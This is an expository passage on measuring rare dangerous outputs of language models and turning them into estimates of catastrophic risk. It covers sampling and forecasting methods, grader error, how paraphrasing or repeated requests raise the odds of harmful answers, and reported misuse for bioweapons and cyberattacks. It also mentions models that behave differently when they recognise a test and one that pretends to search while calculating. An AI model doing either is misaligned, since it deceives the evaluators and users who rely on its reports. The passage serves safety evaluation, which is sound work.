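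Developers still mostly count failures directly. According to Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, one OpenAI study found no cases of a certain misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 900. They also show that finding no failures makes it hard to tell whether a safeguard works. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to avoid a security flaw in the code it writes. A sample of 2,000 answers usually contained no failures, whether it was taken before or after training. It took a few hundred thousand answers to show that the training had helped.

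### Elicitation probability

The rule of three treats all requests alike, but some are much more likely than others to get a dangerous answer. A language model also chooses each word partly at random, so it can answer a request that it refused before. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled reply to it shows a specified behaviour. If 3 of 10,000 replies to one request contain the dangerous information, its elicitation probability is about 0.03%.

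Suppose a model receives n requests with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and gives one reply to each. Request i passes safely with probability 1 − pᵢ, and all of them pass safely with the product of these probabilities. The chance of at least one dangerous answer is therefore

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

If each of 10,000 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%, although no single request looks worrying. If one request always produced a dangerous answer and the other 9,999 never did, the expected number of dangerous answers would also be one, but the situation would be worse in practice because anyone who learned of that request could reuse it. An assessor should report both the chance of at least one dangerous answer and the chance that the worst request produces one.

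Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a test can miss if it checks only one reply per request. They gave five small open models the 313 StrongREJECT requests, such as writing a deceptive email to obtain bank details. First they took only each model's most likely reply to each request. Then they sampled 10,000 replies to each request and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

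| Model | Harmful answer in the single most likely reply | At least one in 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this rise could come from errors by the grader, a model that Angell and colleagues used to decide which replies were harmful. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to produce a harmful answer even if none did. But for Olmo-3-7B, it flagged at least one reply to only 17.9% of requests. If false alarms are equally likely on every request, they affect at most about 1 in 50,000 of that model's replies. At that rate, they can hardly explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B unless the grader is much worse at judging Llama's replies.

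These are weak models by the standards of December 2026, and most of the requests concern harms well below any catastrophic threshold. An assessor can therefore learn little about current systems from the percentages. The lesson about method still applies, because every model that samples its replies gives some replies only rarely.

### Forecasting the worst request

A developer can test a model on thousands of requests, but the model may receive billions once it is deployed. Jones and colleagues address part of this problem with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Their forecast has five steps.

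1. Collect m test requests from the same source as the requests expected in use, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher probability gives a higher score, and the two logarithms spread out the tiny probabilities so that they can be compared.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find S, the share of test requests that score at least as high. S is 1/m for the highest score and 10/m for the tenth.
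4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through these ten points. Extreme-value theory gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line at the top of the range.
5. For n requests in use, set S to 1/n. The line then gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and converting back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) gives a forecast for the worst request among the n.

Suppose a test uses 1,000 requests and, for simplicity, all ten points lie exactly on a line. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is 1 in a million and the highest is 1 in 10,000. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so −ln p shrinks by a factor of 1.5 when the number of requests grows tenfold. Extending the line means dividing by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase in requests.

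| Number of requests | −ln p of the worst one | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (the whole test) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A developer who had sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen no failures. But the forecast is that a million requests will include one that produces a failure about 1 time in 15. This forecast is sensitive to the data. If we draw the line through only the first and tenth points and halve the highest probability to 1 in 20,000, the forecast falls from 6.5% to 2.6%. Using all ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

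Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

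The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If that figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of these errors involved very small probabilities, since the average error was under 2 percentage points in absolute terms. But assessors of catastrophic risk have to estimate very small probabilities, and a one in three chance of an underestimate is too high to rely on a single forecast. It makes sense to repeat the forecast with several sets of test requests and report the whole range. In a related task, forecasting how many requests would exceed a chosen elicitation probability, Jones and colleagues roughly halved the logarithmic error by averaging over many test sets.

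Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses replies that give the same information in other words. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled complete replies and looked for a key term. In that experiment, forecasts of whether the worst request would work more than half the time were correct 75% of the time. Nobody has checked the method at the scale of a popular chatbot. The largest forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test, and all the models are now old.

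### Importance sampling

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for each test request, which is the chance that the model answers it harmfully. Measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of replies. Importance sampling requires fewer, because the assessor samples from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer to correct for the alteration.

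Let t(x) be the probability that the target model gives answer x to a request, and a(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The elicitation probability is the sum of t(x)h(x) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing by a(x) changes nothing:

Σ t(x) h(x) = Σ a(x) × [t(x)/a(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the altered model, so k samples from it give the estimate

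(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × t(xᵢ)/a(xᵢ).

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the altered model was 2,000 times more likely than the target model to give each of those 200. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer, so together they count as 0.1. Dividing by the 1,000 answers sampled gives an estimated rate for the target model of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 1,000 answers sampled from the target model itself would include no harmful ones about 90% of the time.

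Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They compared their estimates with direct counts from 10,000 replies, and left out requests for which those counts were zero. The comparison therefore supports the method for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, but provides almost no support below that. One of their estimates, for Phi-4, is 5 in a trillion, which is too low for a direct count to realistically confirm.

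The formula is correct on average provided that the altered model can give every harmful answer the target model can. In practice, the altered model may give some kinds so rarely that they never appear in the sample. The estimate is then too low, and nothing in the results shows the error. Reichherzer and colleagues found large errors of this kind when they estimated how often a model writes insecure code. The weights worked well for short expressions that could fail in only one way, but sometimes gave very inaccurate estimates for longer code that could fail in several. They therefore also made a second estimate by measuring the failure rate where failures are common and extrapolating back to the original model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. The rates were as low as about 1 in 100,000, and each estimate used no more than about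 1,000 graded answers. Dangerous answers can take many forms, so an assessor should expect the difficulties in estimating their frequency to be more like those for the longer code.

A related approach samples the requests selectively instead of the replies. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates tests on the kinds of input where a model fails most, then corrects for that choice with the same sort of weights. It reports errors of about 1% of the estimate at failure rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, failure rates differed by up to a factor of 2.4, which rounding to "99.9%" would hide.

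Calculating the weights requires the model's exact probabilities, and building the altered version usually requires the model's internal parameters. Developers have both, but outside assessors have them only for open models, unless a developer grants access.

### Estimates from outside, and how to score them

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that needs only a model's replies. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with 1,000 prompts, keeps the tenth that produced the most extreme replies, generates variations on those, and repeats. The probability of the final event is the product of the shares at each stage. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, three stages each had a share of one tenth, and 33.5% of prompts in the last stage reached the target, so the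 probability was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries, whereas direct sampling would have needed about 30,000 to find ten cases.

Eshra and colleagues tested for replies of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments), not for dangerous answers. Length suits the method because a longer reply is visibly closer to the target. A refusal may not show how close the model came to answering, so it is unclear whether the method would work for weapons information. The prompts were artificial strings from a second model's vocabulary, and changing that model changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against reading them as rates in real use. An advantage of testing from outside is that the results include the effect of the provider's filters. In the Claude tests,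 a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts.

With several methods available, someone has to decide which is best, and the answer depends on which errors matter most. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty for a method that estimates a probability as p when the truth is q:

∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

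The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when a method returns zero, as several do for the rarest events. The exponent α sets how much larger the penalty is for an underestimate than for an overestimate. With ε close to zero and α at 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is almost five times the penalty for the high one.

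Parulekar and Liu compared methods on events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, their own method had the smallest errors on two of three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized more, an older method that tends to overestimate did best. The second penalty suits catastrophic harm better, because a missed danger may lead to deaths, while a false alarm wastes money. The models had only one to four layers, and the events were single words, so the ranking may not carry over to a large chatbot. Assessors can still state how serious an underestimate would be before choosing a method.

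### Replaying real conversations

All of these methods need test requests that resemble the ones people will send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method, called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and automatic graders check it for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is a forecast of the rate after release. Once the model is public, the same graders check real conversations to test the forecast.

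The method also reduces the problem of models behaving differently when they recognise a test. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lies about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least half between models, simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. These figures cover only the behaviours both methods measure; across all behaviours, simulation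 was right 84% of the time.

The simulation's forecasts of the rates themselves had a median error of 1.5 times. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, which was 21 times too low; the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated system and the real one, and they expect to reduce those differences. Simulation did not beat the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 behaviours, although it did better where rates had changed substantially.

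For catastrophic risk, the more important limit is the size of the sample. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends using it alongside targeted tests of rare dangers. Suppose 1 message in 100,000 asks for a specified kind of dangerous help and the model gives it 1 time in 1,000. The overall rate is 1 in 100 million messages, which a simulation of a million conversations would almost certainly miss. A service that handles a billion messages a day would still give ten such answers daily. An assessor can estimate this rate by measuring how often people ask in real traffic and multiplying that by how often the model answers in targeted tests.

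Even the first part may be too low. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and it excludes temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People planning a crime may well prefer a temporary chat. Outside assessors have no access to these conversations, but when Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

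### Which models the figures come from

| Work | Models | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Claude 3 and 3.5 | Information about dangerous substances; power-seeking choices |
| Angell and colleagues | Five small open models | Answers to harmful requests; flattery and invented facts |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, a small open model | Insecure code |
| Parulekar and Liu | Experimental models with one to four layers | A single specified word |
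| Eshra and colleagues | Ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Overlong or repetitive replies |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | Twenty kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT |

Jones and colleagues' work is the closest to clause 5.3, and it uses the oldest Claude models. The lowest probabilities that anyone has checked against direct counts come from the smallest models, because researchers can run billions of trials only on models that small. For the same reason, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a tiny model that writes children's stories, and estimates how often its text becomes hard to read. None of these figures is a rate for the leading models of December 2026, so an assessor can reuse the methods but has to measure the current model.

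### When the grader is wrong

Nobody can read millions of replies, so all the large tests rely on automatic graders, which make mistakes. If a grader catches a share s of dangerous answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the reported rate is sp + f(1 − p), where p is the true rate. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000, there will be about 100 false alarms for every dangerous answer, and the reported rate will be about 100 times the true rate.

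People can correct false alarms by reading the flagged answers. Missed dangerous answers are harder to deal with because nobody reads them. They also raise the rule of three's upper bound from 3/n to 3/(sn), where n is the number of tests and s is the share of dangerous answers the grader catches. If the grader catches only half, 3,000 tests with no flagged answers give a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Checking a random sample of unflagged answers does not help much, since dangerous ones are so rare that the sample will probably contain none. A better check is to give the grader answers that experts have already judged dangerous, including vague and oddly worded ones, and count how many it catches.

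Experts are also needed because a grader may not know whether a technical answer is correct. A search for a key term, as in the smaller experiment by Jones and colleagues, counts a useless answer that contains the term and misses a useful one that doesn't. For other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user, Williams and colleagues rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and they warn that future models may reason less openly.

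### Users who adapt

The formula 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) assumes that people send requests without learning from the replies. But someone who wants a dangerous answer can keep asking. If each attempt has probability p of eliciting one, they need about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of success (the rule of three in reverse). That is 30,000 attempts if p is 1 in 10,000, and 300 if p is 1%. Having to make that many attempts is a serious obstacle for someone typing by hand but a minor one for someone with a script, unless the provider notices. The person must also recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which a beginner may be unable to do.

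Rewording a request can raise the chance of getting a harmful answer much more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to find especially effective ones. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from less than 1 in a million to 19% with the most effective paraphrase. A low figure for a single wording is poor evidence that a model is safe on that subject, so assessors should test many wordings and report the highest result as well as the average.

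Angell and colleagues also used 30% of these paraphrases to predict the worst results among the other 70%, with good accuracy. But they divided the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request could fall into both groups. Predicting the response to a new request is harder. People change what they ask when a model gains new tools or abilities, and they share requests that work, so a wording that was one in a million last week may be common today. The assessor can't predict these changes from a sample of past requests, but can limit the resulting error by giving each estimate an expiry date and repeating the test whenever the model, its tools or the pattern of use changes.

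### Harm spread over many answers

A person may also obtain dangerous help in pieces, by asking a series of questions that each look like ordinary chemistry or programming. A grader that reads one reply at a time would pass every reply, and the measured rate of dangerous answers would be zero however large the sample. Williams and colleagues grade only the final reply in each conversation. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts, but they were forecasting behaviour that a grader can recognise in a single reply.

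Angell and colleagues show how importance sampling could cover a whole conversation by multiplying the weights of its replies and using a second model to play the user. They have not tested this, and multiplying many uncertain weights usually makes an estimate less stable. The method also would not help if a user spread the questions over several conversations or accounts.

For this kind of harm, the assessor has to count people or projects instead of answers. One way is to give testers a harmless task of similar structure, let them use the model for several days, and have experts judge everything each tester collected as a whole. The assessor then calculates the share of testers who assembled the complete solution. Such a test can include only a few dozen people, so even a result of zero leaves considerable uncertainty. By the rule of three, if none of 30 testers succeeds, the true share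 could still be as high as 10%.

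## Estimating the likelihood of a disaster

Most dangerous answers lead to no harm. The person who receives one may only be curious, may lack the money to act on it, or may try and fail. To estimate the likelihood of a disaster, an assessor has to consider every stage between the answer and the disaster, and several of these depend more on people than on the model.

### From an answer to an event

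The usual calculation multiplies four quantities:

expected deaths a year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × deaths per success.

An actor is a person or group that tries to cause the harm in question. A model could increase the number of actors by persuading more people that an attack is feasible, and the number of attempts per actor by shortening the preparation. It could also make an attempt more likely to succeed, or a successful attack deadlier.

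Uplift studies mainly provide evidence about an attacker's chance of success, and the rate at which a model gives dangerous answers affects how many attackers get its help. Suppose an attacker succeeds 1% of the time without the model's help and 3% of the time with it. If half of all attackers get the help, the average chance of success is 2%. The estimate of one half has to account for the fact that an attacker can ask many times.

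Most attacks require several steps, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With five steps at 40% each, the attacker succeeds about 1% of the time. A model that raises the chance at one step to 80% doubles the overall chance, as does a model that raises it to 46% at every step. Small improvements throughout an attack can therefore matter as much as a large one that an assessor would notice. The chance at each step must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps worked, because an attacker skilled enough to finish three steps is more likely than average to finish the fourth.

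### An invented example

Suppose people attempt some kind of attack twice a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 2 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 20 a year. If the availability of a model raises this to three attempts a year and a 2% success rate, the expected number is 60, so the model adds 40 expected deaths a year.

In practice, none of these inputs would be known accurately. If each of the three baseline inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27.

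| Baseline inputs | Without the model | With the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three a third as large | 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| As estimated | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| All three times as large | 540 | 1,620 | 1,080 |

The model triples the risk in every row because the table changes only the baseline. An assessor with good evidence about uplift but poor evidence about terrorists can therefore report the ratio with more confidence than the number of deaths. The ratio is uncertain too, as the wide interval from the Active Site laboratory trial showed.

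The top and bottom rows are unlikely, since all three inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each input has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three (with errors spread evenly on a logarithmic scale), the baseline has a 90% chance of lying between about 3 and 134 deaths. Its average is 39, not 20, because large overruns add more deaths than equally likely shortfalls remove. But the errors may well not be independent, since someone who overrates the competence of terrorists will probably overestimate both how many attempts they make and how often they succeed.

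Experience corrects such estimates slowly. In this example, a successful attack happens about once in 50 years without the model and once in 17 years with it. The chance of seeing no successful attack in 20 years is 67% in the first case and 30% in the second, so such a period would be only weak evidence that the model was harmless.

### Six steps for a real estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) turns this arithmetic into a procedure. The researchers, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, developed it using cyberattacks as the example.

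1. Choose the scenarios. Their lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set that is realistic and that AI might affect.
2. Break each scenario into the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps of the attack and the damage.
3. Estimate every quantity for a world without AI, using crime statistics, past cases and expert review. As a check, the team secretly falsified 3 of 12 probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three.
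4. Pick indicators, meaning measurable facts about a model that provide evidence about these quantities. Murray and colleagues use benchmark scores because uplift studies are expensive and soon out of date.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to write a certain kind of malware if a given benchmark task were the hardest its model could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them.
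6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws one value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, multiplies them and repeats the process many times. The output is a range of possible losses instead of a single figure.

The procedure has gaps that matter for catastrophes. It does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although an easier attack would probably attract more people. It also leaves out ways an attack could succeed that nobody thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure probably underestimates risk when a few events cause most of the damage, because its ranges describe uncertainty about the average rather than the full spread of outcomes. They recommend modelling extreme events separately.

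### The results for cyberattacks

The same team applied the procedure to nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). In seven of them, the expected annual loss was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. The expected loss from amateur phishing rose the most. No single one of the four quantities explained most of the increase across the scenarios, so a study that measured only the chance of success would have missed a good part of it.

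These results depend heavily on who made the estimates. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed covered only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, they mostly agreed about probabilities, but the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, sometimes more than ten times as large.

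AI appeared to reduce risk in two scenarios: ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the very expensive outcomes and lowered the average. At least part of the reduction therefore comes from the method.

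Murray and colleagues rightly call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Comparing steps and scenarios can still help an assessor decide what to investigate next, provided that people check the simulated answers.

### What past attacks can tell an assessor

There are few past chemical and biological attacks on which to base an estimate. Most discussions start from the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo by the cult Aum Shinrikyo. The cult had planned to spread the nerve agent as an aerosol, which could have killed hundreds or thousands of people, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Instead, members punctured bags of liquid on trains, and 14 people died. The cult had already made the chemical, so its choice of delivery method alone may have changed the death toll by a factor of a hundred. Estimating only whether an attack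 would succeed leaves out this variation in the number of deaths.

The deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The country trains nearly 10,000 people to doctoral level in biology and medicine every year, so a lack of skill cannot be the only reason that attacks are rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that people with the skills to use a biological weapon do not necessarily want to use one. If motive is scarcer than skill, teaching the skills to ten times as many people would increase the number of attacks less than tenfold.

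Casualty data are also heavy-tailed, meaning that a few events account for a large share of the deaths. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch found this pattern in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), a study of attacks worldwide since 1968. Among the deadlier attacks, one that killed ten times as many people was roughly 25 times as rare. Frequency therefore fell faster with severity than under the 1/N rule used earlier to illustrate severity thresholds. However, the data come mostly from attacks with bombs and guns, and the same curve may not apply to an epidemic, which spreads by itself.

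An average from such data is usually too low. Suppose that, of 1,000 successful attacks, 900 kill one person each, 99 kill ten each and one kills 100,000. The average is about 102 deaths. An assessor who had seen 100 of these attacks would have a 90% chance of missing the largest, and would then put the average at about two. More records of small attacks would hardly help. To estimate deaths per successful attack, the assessor needs a separate estimate of the worst plausible case, based on how the weapon or disease behaves.

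### Evidence of real attempts

Until recently, estimates of how many dangerous people would use AI were close to guesswork. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, described activity the company had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) lists work on how viruses spread and evade immunity, on bird flu in mammals, on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and on toxins.

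The users were working scientists, and Anthropic could not tell whether they intended harm. One wanted help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus. Anthropic blocked the request and later found a link to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. The research could also have contributed to a vaccine. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, was more alarmed. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), he argued that Russia, China and North Korea still develop prohibited biological weapons and that only trusted researchers should have access to such capable models.

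McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days. An assessor cannot count all of these as attempts in the formula, because nobody knows what share aimed at a weapon. If every month brought as many new ones, there would be roughly 400 a year. If one in 100 aimed at a weapon, there would be four attempts a year, but if one in 10,000 did, there would be one every 25 years. The count also excludes users of other companies' models. The cases do show that an assessor should model skilled scientists and states as well as lone beginners.

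The evidence of intent is much clearer for conventional weapons. Anthropic found that a group in northern Yemen had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently unsuccessfully, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Such troubleshooting may have its greatest effect on the number of attempts per actor, because a group that learns quickly from a failure can soon try again.

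Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they described both main factions using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other systems to plan attacks, support weapons work and review missions afterwards. Other extremists have shared prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, according to researchers quoted by DW.

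Juelich's findings show that violent groups use AI for more than propaganda. The study doesn't compare the attacks with similar ones planned without AI, so it can't show how many more people died as a result. The members also described explosives and ordinary military operations, with which the group already had experience. An assessor can use the study to raise the estimated share of violent groups that would turn to AI, but it provides little evidence about their chance of success with an unfamiliar weapon.

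Exceptional cybercriminals matter more than typical ones to the likelihood of a catastrophe. Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools* reports that researchers from Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde studied more than 100 million posts from underground forums and found that most offenders lack the skills to use AI effectively. Anthropic describes one criminal who broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. These findings can both be true, since the forums show typical offenders and Anthropic chose its most notable cases.

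### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives the most complete public estimate for a biological attack. It covers individuals or very small groups that try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could currently produce such a virus and avoid being stopped, but that only a tiny fraction of them would try in a given year. He estimates that about one attack in five would grow into an epidemic, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths.

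Righetti then assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helps them write workable attack plans. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, mainly because he thinks the newly capable people are less likely to try than specialists are. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. (Multiplying his central figures by hand gives higher totals, probably because his simulations use lopsided ranges.)

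The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports a survey in which 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then under various assumptions about AI. For a later paper, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results of the Active Site trial came out and 65 of them again afterwards.

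| Source of the estimate | Baseline, per year | With more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Eleven reviewers of Righetti's work | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, virology test | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matches the best team of virologists |
| Forecasting Research Institute, laboratory work | 0.3% | 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza; 0.4% with safeguards as well |
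| Parry and colleagues | 0.3% before the trial results, 0.2% after | 0.7% if a later trial finds that AI raises success from 5% to 25% |

The estimates in the table cover different events. Righetti counts only deliberate attacks by very small groups, whereas the two surveys include laboratory accidents, and the later one also includes outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The Delphi panel's 21% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks covers five years and includes financial losses, so it does not belong in the table.

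The most encouraging figure, 0.4%, applies if AI companies protect their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The median expert thought these measures would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds in this scenario. This opinion assumes that the measures work as intended, and nobody has tested them together.

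The 1.5% is harder to interpret. Most participants did not expect AI to match the best virologists on the test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the testing organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already did so in April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' own forecast for 2028 should have been about 1.5%, but the median in the later survey was still 0.3%. The two groups were different, and some people may not have known about o3. Forecasters may also have taken the test less seriously once a model had passed it and no disaster had followed. Whatever the reason, a forecast that depends on a benchmark needs a new survey once a model reaches it.

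The trial results changed opinions modestly. Of the 65 people who answered twice, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. Virologists had predicted the trial results least accurately, which is a reason not to rely on specialists alone. The median first estimate was 0.3%, but it does not represent a consensus, because the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Respondents did agree that a fivefold rise in laboratory success would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker would still need a motive and money and would still have to evade the police.

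### Experts who think chatbots add little

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that scientists do not agree on how much risk AI poses in biology. Some think the risk is very small. A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks names Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, both experienced in synthetic virus design, among the biologists who dismiss the danger. Those who dismiss it argue that designing a virus is so hard that AI adds nothing to what the best humans can do, and that producing one takes more expertise than an attacker could gather.

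The bioengineer rejects that view but considers chatbots less of a concern than specialised design tools. Every route to a released virus still requires a trained technician, but tens of thousands of people have those skills and many laboratories have the equipment.

The strongest argument that chatbots have only a small effect on the likelihood of a disaster is that an attacker also needs motive and practical skill, which better answers do not directly supply. The Active Site trial is weaker evidence for a small effect because it was small and is now out of date. Even a small increase in likelihood can add a lot of expected harm. If chatbots raised the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.1 percentage points, and the epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, they would add 2,500 expected deaths a year. People who call the added risk small should therefore say whether they mean the probability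 or the expected harm.

### Numbers or capability thresholds

Supporters of explicit estimates argue that a number reveals the assumptions behind it. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may disagree by a factor of 100 without noticing. Once they fill in the same formula, they can see whether they differ about terrorists, laboratories or the police. Numbers also make it possible to compare the risk with other dangers, and evidence can show them to be wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in losses, which its builders would have to revise if losses stayed flat.

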